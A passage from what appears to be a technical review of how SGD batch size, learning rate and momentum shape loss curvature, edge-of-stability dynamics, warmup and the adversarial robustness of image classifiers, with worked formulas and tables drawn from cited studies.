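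The formula describes a balance inside one basin and does not explain how training selects a basin. Jastrzębski and colleagues address that with a different calculation, which assumes equally strong noise in every direction and an extremely long run. They call these assumptions too restrictive for practical training. Under them, the odds of ending in one minimum rather than another are the product of two factors. One depends on how wide the minima are, and the other on the difference in their losses divided by the noise level. More noise makes depth matter less, so width matters relatively more. But if the two minima have the same loss, the second factor is 1 at any noise level, and the odds do not depend on batch size. This makes it hard to explain the 2018 networks with the calculation, because they all had a training loss near zero.

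Their experiments are more persuasive. A VGG network on CIFAR-10 learned at nearly the same pace per epoch with a learning rate η of 0.001 and a batch size B of 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640. In another test, they varied the noise during training by cycling either the learning rate or the batch size over a fivefold range. Cycling the learning rate ended with λ_θ at 10.96 and test accuracy at 90.23%, and cycling the batch size ended with 9.04 and 90.24%. A constant schedule, with its learning rate also tuned, ended with 19.46 and 88.17%. They also trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and found lower λ_θ and higher validation accuracy as η/B rose.

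The correspondence eventually fails. When Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied η = 0.1 and B = 50 by the same factor, the learning curves separated once the factor became too large, and this happened at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) points out that the noise variance also need not be proportional to 1/B with batch normalization, which C1 uses. The flat lines for C1 suggest that neither problem was severe in the retest.

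The constant ratio is also specific to SGD. For adaptive optimizers such as Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule instead. Keskar and colleagues trained the 2016 networks with Adam, so a similar retest of those networks would need a different rule.

### Less noise or less training?

For a given number of epochs, holding η/B constant fixes not only the noise but also the time that passes in the SDE, which is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. With 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 epochs take 62,500 updates at B = 64 and about 1,950 at B = 2,048.

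| Setting | B | Learning rate | Updates | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 64 | 0.01 | 62,500 | 625 |
| Fixed rate | 2,048 | 0.01 | 1,953 | 19.5 |
| Constant ratio | 64 | 0.01 | 62,500 | 625 |
| Constant ratio | 2,048 | 0.32 | 1,953 | 625 |
| 2018 schedule | 64 | 0.01, halved | 62,500 | 625 |
| 2018 schedule | 2,048 | 0.01, halved | 1,953 | 19.5 |

In the last two rows, momentum of 0.9 counts as a tenfold increase in the learning rate. Halving the rate every five epochs makes 100 epochs equivalent to about ten at the initial rate, and momentum raises this to about 100, so the totals match those for the fixed rate.

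A batch 32 times larger at the same learning rate therefore gets 1/32 of the training, measured by the summed learning rate, and 1/32 of the noise ratio, η/B. Training for E epochs on N images takes EN/B updates, so the summed learning rate is EN · (η/B). When the number of epochs is fixed, this sum is always proportional to the noise ratio, so the effect of less training can't be separated from the effect of less noise.

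The difference in training can be large. Along a direction with curvature λ, small gradient steps multiply the distance to the minimum by about e^(−λS), where S is the summed learning rate. For λ = 1, sums of 625 and 19.5 both bring the weights almost to the minimum. For λ = 0.01, a sum of 625 leaves 0.2% of the original distance, while the large-batch network's sum of 19.5 leaves 82%. The large-batch network would therefore have learned what depends on the steep directions but very little of what depends on the flat ones.

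Theorists working on simpler models also measure training by the summed learning rate, which *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) calls "intrinsic time". *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a smaller learning rate or a larger batch adds less noise but leaves less intrinsic time for learning and for forgetting the noise from early training.

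A further run with B = 2,048 and η = 0.01 for 3,200 epochs could separate the two explanations, because it would give a summed learning rate of 625 while keeping η/B 32 times lower than at B = 64. If robust accuracy recovered, the large-batch networks had trained too little. Otherwise, the cause was too little noise. Kamath and colleagues did not try this. Hoffer and colleagues ran a similar comparison, giving large and small batches equal numbers of updates, but they measured only clean accuracy.

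An experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues provides some evidence for the role of noise, because too little training is a less likely explanation for its results. They gave random labels to 25% or 50% of the MNIST training images, trained networks for up to 1,000 epochs, and compared them once they had memorized at least 99.9% of the random labels. Networks trained at a higher η/B still did better on validation images and had smaller Hessians (the correlation between Hessian size and η/B was −0.58). However, networks with the same training accuracy may not have had the same amount of training, and the experiment did not include adversarial attacks.

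### Whether the 2018 networks had the same problem

These totals may not apply to the original networks, because Yao and colleagues give the halving schedule only for their adversarial training experiment. For the batch-size comparison, they mention only a common starting learning rate and momentum, and a training loss of 0.001 or better. Kamath and colleagues assumed that the schedule applied to both experiments.

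If the learning rate followed this schedule, extra epochs would have added little. Half of the summed learning rate falls in the first five epochs, which is about 98 updates at B = 2,048 with 40,000 images, and 99.9% falls in the first 50 epochs. With the 50,000 images that Yao and colleagues used, the summed learning rate at B = 2,048 could never exceed about 24. Their C1 network still classified every training image correctly at that batch size, so it was not undertrained in the ordinary sense.

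The retrained networks may have been undertrained, since Kamath and colleagues stopped at 100 epochs whatever the loss was and do not report training loss. Their networks' clean accuracy also declined as the batch grew, whereas in the 2018 table C1's clean accuracy was about the same at B = 16 and B = 2,048. Some of the lost robustness in the retest could therefore come from lower clean accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies before the attack cannot count towards robust accuracy. Lower clean accuracy would not explain the much larger fall in robustness in the 2018 table.

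### What momentum adds

Kamath and colleagues repeated the fixed-rate runs with momentum of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. More momentum raised clean accuracy and lowered λ_θ, and in most cases it also raised robust accuracy. They tried fewer momentum values with a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size. In those runs, more momentum still lowered λ_θ in most cases but had no consistent effect on robust accuracy.

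Raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 increases both the noise ratio and the summed learning rate about tenfold. For B = 2,048 at the fixed rate, the summed learning rate rises from 19.5 to 195, which on a logarithmic scale is much of the way to the 625 reached at the constant ratio without momentum. At the constant ratio, it rises from 625 to 6,250, and the networks gained little from the increase. Robustness seems to improve with more training or more noise up to a point and then level off.

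The small-batch end of the 2018 table fits this. From B = 16 to B = 64, C1 lost no robust accuracy, although the ratio of learning rate to batch size fell fourfold if the learning rate was the same. The amount of training perhaps explains this levelling off more easily than noise does, since a network that has finished learning has little left to gain. But the effect of noise could also have a threshold, so this is only weak evidence.

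The algorithm printed in the 2020 account of momentum updates the weights after every example, which would make batch size irrelevant when momentum is zero. Batch size did matter in the fixed-rate runs, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the code.

### A network that became sharper and more robust

For StdCNN on Fashion-MNIST at the fixed learning rate, larger batches raised λ_θ, as they did elsewhere, but here they also raised robust accuracy under both FGSM and PGD.

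This result shows that high weight curvature does not always go with low robust accuracy, even among copies of one network that differ only in batch size. It also shows that a larger batch at an unchanged learning rate does not always make a network easier to fool. Yao and colleagues had already used least squares to argue against a general link between weight curvature and robustness, but here the link failed in a trained image classifier of the kind they studied.

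Kamath and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may come from the shorter training at large batch sizes. With 55,000 images, the summed learning rate is about 859 at B = 64 and 27 at B = 2,048. If weights grow during training, a network that stops early has smaller weights, so its scores change less when an attacker shifts the pixels. Less training would then protect the network here, although it would have to make C1 more vulnerable.

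One network on one data set is enough to disprove a universal rule but gives little evidence of how often the rule fails. The attack was also very strong for clothing pictures. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 lets an attacker change every pixel by almost a third of the range, which can erase much of the contrast between a shirt and a coat. Differences in robust accuracy at that ε may not hold for the smaller changes that a viewer would overlook.

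## Learning rate as the main control on curvature

Kamath and colleagues lowered the weight curvature λ_θ at large batch sizes just by raising the learning rate. More gradient noise could explain this, but gradient descent also has a stability limit that depends on the learning rate and applies even without noise.

### The stability limit

As in the earlier one-weight example, if the loss is ½λz² at a distance z from the minimum, the gradient is λz and each update multiplies z by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. The limit is 200 at η = 0.01 and 6.25 at η = 0.32. The table shows how the distance changes near the limit at η = 0.01, starting from 1.

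| λ | Factor per update | Distance after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 200 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.59 |

The minus sign again means that each update overshoots the minimum. A direction with λ = 190 is stable at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.32 the distance from the minimum would grow about sixtyfold per update.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, λ_θ, determines whether training is stable.

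Momentum raises the curvature limit from 2/η to 2(1 + m)/η. Near the limit, the gradient changes sign at every update, so past gradients partly cancel and the steps are smaller by a factor of 1 + m (1 − m + m² − … = 1/(1 + m)). *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives this limit and a lower one for Nesterov momentum, 2(1 + m)/(η(1 + 2m)). At η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, the two limits are 380 and about 136.

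### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent usually reaches this limit and stays there. In one experiment, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. λ_θ rose during training, a tendency they call progressive sharpening and could not explain. When λ_θ passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, and about 215 updates later the loss spiked.

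The loss then began falling again, though unevenly, and λ_θ stayed at or just above 2/η. This behavior is called the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing. In another run, reducing η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 updates made λ_θ rise immediately until it reached the new limit of 300, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a similar plateau near 4 in a three-layer network at η = 0.5.

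A small enough learning rate would keep λ_θ below the limit, but training would be very slow. Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for a VGG network with batch normalization, and found that λ_θ rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. At η = 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 updates.

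In 2023, Damian and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training does not diverge. When the weights swing to a distance z from the bottom of a valley, the loss rises by about ½λz², where λ is the curvature. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving along the valley to a place where λ is smaller. The pull towards lower curvature grows with z², so it eventually outweighs progressive sharpening, and the swings die down.

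Cross-entropy loss is a partial exception, because λ_θ usually drops near the end of training as the network becomes confident and the loss itself has less curvature. This is probably why the networks in the 2018 study by Yao and colleagues ended well below the limit. If Yao and colleagues trained C1 with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, as Kamath and colleagues assumed, the full-batch limit was at least 380, but λ_θ was only 80 at B = 2,048 and 0.64 at B = 16. The full-batch limit is the same at every batch size, so it can't explain why λ_θ rose with B.

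### Why smaller batches have lower curvature

In minibatch training, λ_θ usually levels off below 2/η, and it does so at a lower value when the batch is smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, traced this to the fact that each update depends on the curvature of the loss on its own minibatch. They define

batch sharpness = average of (gᵀHg) / average of ‖g‖²,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one minibatch, and the averages run over all possible minibatches. This is the typical curvature in the direction of the step that SGD takes.

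Batch sharpness can exceed λ_θ even with only two weights and two training examples. Let the loss be ½aw₁² on the first example and ½aw₂² on the second. The average loss is ¼a(w₁² + w₂²), so λ_θ = a/2. With both examples in the batch, training is stable if a/2 < 2/η. With B = 1, each update multiplies one of the weights by 1 − ηa, so training is stable only if a < 2/η, which means λ_θ < 1/η. At η = 0.01, λ_θ can reach 200 with the full batch but only 100 with single examples. Batch sharpness at B = 1 equals a, which is twice λ_θ, so its limit is still 2/η.

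Andreyev and Beneventano found that batch sharpness settles near 2/η across a wide range of batch sizes. They tested fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mostly on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss. In every setting, λ_θ levelled off at a lower value when batches were smaller. Above a certain batch size, this plateau approached its full-batch value. When they reduced the batch size partway through a run, training became briefly unstable and λ_θ fell, even though it was already below 2/η. Batch sharpness, not λ_θ, must therefore have limited training.

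They also compared SGD at B = 16 with full-batch training plus added noise. Like SGD, randomly reweighting the training examples, a method used earlier by Hoffer and colleagues, kept λ_θ well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not. This is a problem for the stochastic differential equation behind the constant-ratio rule, because the equation includes gradient noise but ignores how the Hessian varies between minibatches.

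Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the distance s between λ_θ and 2/η. Let z again be the displacement along the top eigenvector, and let v be the variance of the minibatch gradient in that direction. Near the limit, each update multiplies z by −(1 − ηs) and adds noise of variance η²v. The average of z² holds steady when

s ≈ ηv / (2 · average z²).

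Progressive sharpening raises λ_θ at rate a, and the swings lower it at rate ½b · z², where b measures how strongly the swings reduce curvature. The two rates balance when the average of z² is 2a/b, which gives s ≈ ηbv/(4a).

The variance v is proportional to 1/B, so if a and b stay the same, the gap s is proportional to η/B. Raising η and B by the same factor should then leave the gap unchanged while lowering 2/η, so λ_θ should fall. This is only a rough prediction, because a and b can change during training and between settings. Andreyev and Beneventano found that no simple power of B described the gap in their experiments. They also found that λ_θ depends on the history of the run. It ends lower if the learning rate falls partway through training than if training uses the smaller rate from the start.

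Momentum makes the batch size matter more. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that batch sharpness levels off at 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones, or 20 and 380 at η = 0.01 and m = 0.9. A larger batch can therefore raise this level 19-fold at the same learning rate, which may account for part of the 125-fold rise in λ_θ in the 2018 table. The small-batch value falls as momentum increases, which fits the finding by Kamath and colleagues that more momentum lowers λ_θ, while the full-batch limit rises with momentum and would suggest the opposite.

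### How warmup lowers curvature

A new network may start in a region where λ_θ is too high for the intended learning rate. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) studied a wide residual network without batch normalization in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. At η = 0.1, the network diverged within three updates. When they raised η gradually to 0.1 over 1,000 updates, λ_θ fell during the increase and training succeeded.

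If η is slightly above 2/λ_θ, training is unstable until the weights reach a flatter region, but if η is far above it, training diverges. Warmup works because it raises η gradually, so the limit on curvature, 2/η, falls a little at a time. Gilmer and colleagues saw λ_θ stay close to this limit for much of the warmup. This also suggests why constant warmup worked badly in the ImageNet experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where the jump in η from 0.1 to 3.2 lowered the limit 32-fold in a single update.

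Starting at low curvature can replace warmup. MetaInit, which searches for such a starting point, let the wide residual network train at η = 0.1 without warmup. The best accuracy was 97.1% with MetaInit and 97.2% with warmup. Some networks need neither. Gilmer and colleagues saw no benefit from warmup for the standard ResNet-50 or for the wide residual network with batch normalization at the learning rates they tried. But Goyal and colleagues gained 1.1 points from gradual warmup on a ResNet-50, so the benefit must also depend on the rest of the training setup.

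Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, tested several kinds of network with both SGD and Adam and concluded that warmup helps mainly by allowing a higher final learning rate. At a given final rate, a longer warmup added little. Some networks start at high curvature and become flatter by themselves, so a slow warmup can give them time to flatten before the learning rate gets high. Others start flat and become sharper until λ_θ reaches the limit 2/η, which falls as the learning rate η rises. Small instabilities then hold λ_θ near 2/η for the rest of the warmup.

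The limit also affects how much a larger batch can speed up training. Gilmer and colleagues trained three versions of the wide residual network at batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, searching for the best learning rate each time. For the version with batch normalization, which had low curvature, the best rate rose almost in proportion to the batch size B, and the number of updates needed fell almost in proportion. For the version with the highest curvature, the best rate stayed near 0.003, which was almost always the largest rate at which training did not diverge, and larger batches barely reduced the number of updates. High curvature may be why C1 failed when Yao and colleagues applied the linear scaling rule at B = 10,000.

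### Lower curvature without better accuracy

If flatness made networks more accurate, a higher learning rate should help at any batch size. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this by training VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. They used batch sizes of 100 and 5,000, stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, and averaged each result over five runs.

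Raising the learning rate η lowered the curvature λ_θ at both B = 100 and B = 5,000. At B = 5,000, λ_θ ended close to 2/η, as the full-batch theory predicts. Test accuracy kept improving with η at B = 100 but levelled off at B = 5,000. Between these sizes, the benefit of a high learning rate shrank steadily as the batch size increased.

λ_θ was generally lower for the small batch, so perhaps flatness helps only once λ_θ is low enough. The data do not support this. Some small-batch and large-batch networks had similar λ_θ, and the small-batch ones were much more accurate.

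Kaur and colleagues then raised the learning rate and batch size together, increasing η from 0.005 to 0.025 and B from 100 to 500 to keep η/B at 1/20,000. λ_θ fell, but test accuracy stayed about the same. The result was similar at other ratios and in a 32-layer residual network without batch normalization. Accuracy therefore followed η/B, while λ_θ also depended on the learning rate itself.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains the network to have a low loss throughout a small region around its weights. It minimises

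max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e),

where e is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest change allowed. This resembles adversarial training, but the perturbation applies to the weights instead of the image. At a minimum, the worst loss in the region is about L(θ) + ½ρ²λ_θ, so a larger ρ penalises curvature more strongly. In practice, SAM approximates the worst e by taking a step of length ρ along the gradient. It then computes a new gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

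The table compares SAM with the other changes Kaur and colleagues tested. They tested dropout, which switches off each hidden unit with a given probability during training, on a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The other rows are for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Batch | λ_θ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher η | Small | Lower | Higher |
| Higher η | Large | Lower | Levels off |
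| Higher η and B, same ratio | Small | Lower | About the same |
| SAM with larger ρ | Small | Lower | Higher |
| SAM with larger ρ | Large | Lower | Level or slightly lower |
| Dropout up to 0.2 | Both | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Much more dropout | Both | Lower | Lower |
| Adding batch normalization | Both | Mostly similar | Lower at small η, higher at large η |

Every change except batch normalization lowered λ_θ, but accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the change. λ_θ is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy across these settings, although it may still have some effect on accuracy that is outweighed by other effects of the same changes.

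The large-batch results also depend on the network. With batch normalization, both a higher learning rate and SAM improved accuracy at the large batch size, though the SAM result comes from a single run per setting. λ_θ is also hard to compare between networks with and without batch normalization, because normalization changes how the loss responds to the scale of the weights. Kaur and colleagues computed λ_θ on only part of the training set to save time, and caution that other measures of flatness, such as the sum of the eigenvalues, may behave differently.

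### Why the constant-ratio results differ

Kamath and colleagues also raised η and B together but saw almost no change in λ_θ. They covered a wider range of batch sizes than the fivefold increase described above, so one would expect a larger drop.

Perhaps the best explanation is that the two studies stopped training at different points. At B = 5,000, the networks of Kaur and colleagues still had λ_θ near 2/η when they reached 99% training accuracy. Kamath and colleagues trained for 100 epochs regardless of accuracy. By then, their networks may have been confident enough for λ_θ to have dropped well below the limit, so that the limit no longer affected its final value. At their ratio of η to B, the limit is 200 for B = 64 and 6.25 for B = 2,048. If λ_θ had fallen to about 1 in both cases, the plots would be flat even if the limits had kept the two networks at very different curvatures earlier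 in training.

Batch normalization is a weaker explanation. C1 and ResNet18 use it, and VGG-11 here did not. But Kamath and colleagues also found little variation in M1, which has no batch normalization, and Kaur and colleagues found that adding batch normalization changed λ_θ little at most learning rates.

Kamath and colleagues' plot could also hide a real decline, because it shows the constant-ratio runs on the same axes as runs in which λ_θ rose steeply with batch size. On a scale that reaches 80, a drop from 2 to 1 would be almost invisible. Measuring λ_θ throughout training in both sets of networks would show whether the stopping point explains the difference, but neither study reports this comparison.

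### Whether the top eigenvalue still matters

Some researchers continue to treat λ_θ as important for accuracy on new data. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, argue that lowering the largest eigenvalue matters more than lowering the sum of all the eigenvalues. They cite work that links flat minima to better generalization, and the success of SAM. Their own contribution is a formula for an upper limit on λ_θ in small networks with smooth activation functions. It builds on the general bound

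λ_θ ≤ μ + √(D − 1) · σ,

where D is the number of weights, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a two-weight loss with eigenvalues 4 and 2, the bound is 3 + 1 = 4, which is exact. The formula connects curvature to the size of the weights, the width of the hidden layer and how similar the training examples are to one another. It does not test whether lower curvature improves accuracy.

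Andreyev and Beneventano are more cautious. They suggest their results help explain why small batches find flatter solutions that often generalize better, but they leave open whether the edge of stability itself is good for a network's performance.

Large comparisons of trained networks give limited support to sharpness as a predictor of generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had Kendall rank correlations with generalization of 0.360 and 0.398. A correlation of 0.398 means the measure puts about 70% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2026 paper suggests that combining the two quantities in a fixed formula may be part of the problem,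 and studies them separately.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness often correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization, as one would expect if the learning rate controls curvature directly. Its experiments included vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. Measuring generalization by the gap between training and test error instead of by test error made little difference to the correlations.

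A better measure of flatness might still succeed where λ_θ fails. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one based on how evenly curvature is spread across all the Hessian's eigenvalues. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on several other tasks, it correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the other sharpness measures. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the reported correlations use the best-performing value, which favours it over measures without one.

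## Whether flatness in the weights protects against changes to the input

Kaur and colleagues found that lower weight curvature λ_θ does not reliably improve accuracy on ordinary test images. λ_θ is even less directly connected to attacks, because an attack changes only the image, not the weights. Yao and colleagues used least squares to argue that λ_θ and robust accuracy need not be related.

### Equal weight curvature, unequal robustness

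Their argument is easiest to see in a linear model with more than one weight, output θ·x and loss (θ·x − y)². Its Hessian is 2xxᵀ with respect to the weights and 2θθᵀ with respect to the input. The weight curvature depends only on the data, so it is the same whatever weights training finds.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0.01) with y = 1. Two quite different sets of weights fit it exactly.

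| | θ = (1, 0) | θ = (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Weight curvature λ_θ | 2.0002 | 2.0002 |
| Input curvature λ_x | 2 | 20,000 |
| Smallest L2 change to x that shifts the output by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The model on the right amplifies a faint feature a hundredfold, so a tiny change to that feature can change its output substantially, and λ_θ does not reflect this. However, λ_θ is the same for all weights in least squares, whereas in a deep network it depends on them. The example therefore rules out a general law but not a link within neural networks.

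### Turning a change in the image into a change in the weights

The best argument for such a link comes from Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. It starts from the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let f be the network's output, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule,

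∇_{W₁} f = g xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀ g.

The weight gradient has length ‖g‖·‖x‖. The input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the most that W₁ can stretch any vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_{W₁} f‖.

The same reasoning works for changes of any size. Changing the image by δ shifts the first layer's output by W₁δ, and adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ shifts it by the same amount. A small change to the image therefore can't affect the network's output much if no small change to the weights does.

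The next step connects the weight gradient to curvature. Suppose the loss is the average of ½(f − y)² over the training set. Its Hessian is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. If the network fits every example exactly, f − y is zero and only ∇f∇fᵀ remains. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, then equals the average of ‖∇f‖², and so

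average of ‖∇ₓ f‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · trace(H).

For example, a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. If ‖W₁‖ = 2 and the trace is 100, the typical input gradient is at most 2/28 · √100, or about 0.71. With labels of +1 and −1, an attacker has to shift the output by 1 to reach the decision boundary. If the gradient is 0.71 at the image and stays the same along the way, this takes an L2 change of about 1.4. If the trace is 10,000, the bound guarantees that the attacker needs a change of only about 0.14 or more.

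Ma and Ying compared the weight and input gradients in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20, and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients correlated strongly, and both tended to be smaller at high learning rates and small batch sizes.

They also give a reason why batch size should matter. For the average squared distance from a minimum to stay bounded under SGD, the fourth power of the derivative of f with respect to each weight must average at most 4B/η², where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. A larger batch at the same learning rate therefore permits larger derivatives, but raising η in proportion to B tightens the limit.

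In *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), Dherin, Munn and colleagues extended the inequality to all layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights, so the same kind of bound holds for each, with an extra factor for how much the earlier layers amplify a change in the image. They measured "geometric complexity", the squared length of the gradient of the scores with respect to the input, averaged over the training set. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was lower at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes, although every network reached zero training loss. It also fell when they steered training towards flatter regions by strengthening a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. That is better evidence for a link than a comparison of batch sizes, because the penalty targets flatness directly.

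### Where the argument breaks down

The bound depends on ‖W₁‖, which can grow during training: in Ma and Ying's Fashion-MNIST network it rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 updates, weakening the bound on the squared gradient almost fivefold. They argue that SGD will not enlarge only the first layer's weights, because the balance between neighbouring ReLU layers hardly changes during training. Batch normalization upsets this balance by cancelling the scale of the preceding weights. Larger weights can then lower the measured curvature without changing the input gradient, as may have happened in the small-batch networks of 2016.

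The derivation also assumes that every entry of W₁ can change independently. The inequality can fail for a convolutional layer, which applies the same filter at every position. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and a network applies a filter with a single weight w, then subtracts one filtered pixel from the other. The output is zero for every w, so the weight gradient is zero, but the input gradient is (w, −w). All the networks in the 2018 study were convolutional. The measurements on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 suggest that the two gradients still tend to rise and fall together in such networks, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

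Another limitation is that the bound applies only at the training images, while robust accuracy is usually measured on altered test images. Dherin and colleagues point out that a network can be smooth at its training data and change steeply elsewhere. Ma and Ying extend the bound to nearby images by assuming that the weight gradient does not grow too much when the weights move slightly, but the resulting guarantee is very loose. Its simplest version contains a factor of about 4.5 million for 50,000 training images, a million weights and η = 0.01, and this factor does not depend on the batch size.

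Even a tight bound would show only that flat networks are smooth, whereas the argument about large batches depends on sharp networks being easy to fool. For that, an attacker would have to reproduce the effect of a harmful weight change Δ with an image change δ that satisfies W₁δ = Δx. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that this is possible in language models because their embedding layers can produce any output. They conclude that fragility to the worst weight changes implies fragility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. But someone typing a prompt can choose only among whole tokens, so the required δ may not be available. In the 2018 network C1, the first layer turns 3,072 pixel values into at least 16,384 outputs, so most shifts in those outputs do not correspond to any change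 in the image. The steepest weight direction may also lie in a later layer.

### How far an attacker has to move the image

Curvature with respect to the input is more directly connected to robustness. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derives bounds on the smallest L2 change that fools a two-class classifier. It approximates the loss around an image using the gradient g and the Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is λ_x. The classifier makes a mistake once the loss exceeds ln 2, where the correct class has a probability of one half, and c is the increase in loss needed to reach that point.

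A change of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½λ_x r². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the shortest change that could succeed:

r ≥ (‖g‖/λ_x) · (√(1 + 2λ_x c/‖g‖²) − 1).

The attacker can also move along the top eigenvector u, which gives an upper limit on the smallest change. The formula is the same except that |g·u| replaces ‖g‖. The table uses ‖g‖ = 1, |g·u| = 0.5 and c = 0.5.

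| λ_x | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

With the gradient and c fixed, higher input curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by lowering the loss's curvature with respect to the input. They took naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks and trained them for 20 more epochs with a penalty on how much the input gradient changes over a short step. A ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8 pixel levels rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A wider network reached 41.4% under the same attack, and 41.1% when PGD ran for 100 steps. Accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement.

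The two groups measured curvature at different scales, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2018 finding by Yao and colleagues that λ_x did not track robust accuracy. Yao and colleagues computed curvature at a single point, which misses the bends in a ReLU network that an attack crosses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite step apart to capture changes over a larger distance.

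Curvature at a point is also misleading when a network is confident. The table applies the formula at x = 1 to the earlier one-pixel classifier, which becomes more confident as its weight θ grows. With one pixel, the upper and lower limits are equal, so the formula gives a single prediction.

| θ | Size of input gradient | λ_x | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 1.03 | 1 |
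| 5 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 17.4 | 1 |

At θ = 10 the loss is so flat at x = 1 that the formula gives a distance 17 times too large. The quadratic approximation does not capture how steeply the loss rises near the boundary.

### Confidence flattens the loss

A larger margin also lowers weight curvature. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^{−m}), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Its second derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This falls from 0.00665 at m = 5 to 0.0000454 at m = 10, a factor of about 146.

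Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin. For an image whose margin goes from 5 to 10, the loss's second derivatives with respect to those weights fall 146-fold. Second derivatives within each earlier layer fall about 37-fold, because the doubled last layer also makes the score twice as sensitive to earlier weights. But no image changes class, so the adversarial examples are exactly the same. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it produces the same altered images for both networks. With squared loss, a network can't be flattened this way, because doubling the output would spoil the fit.

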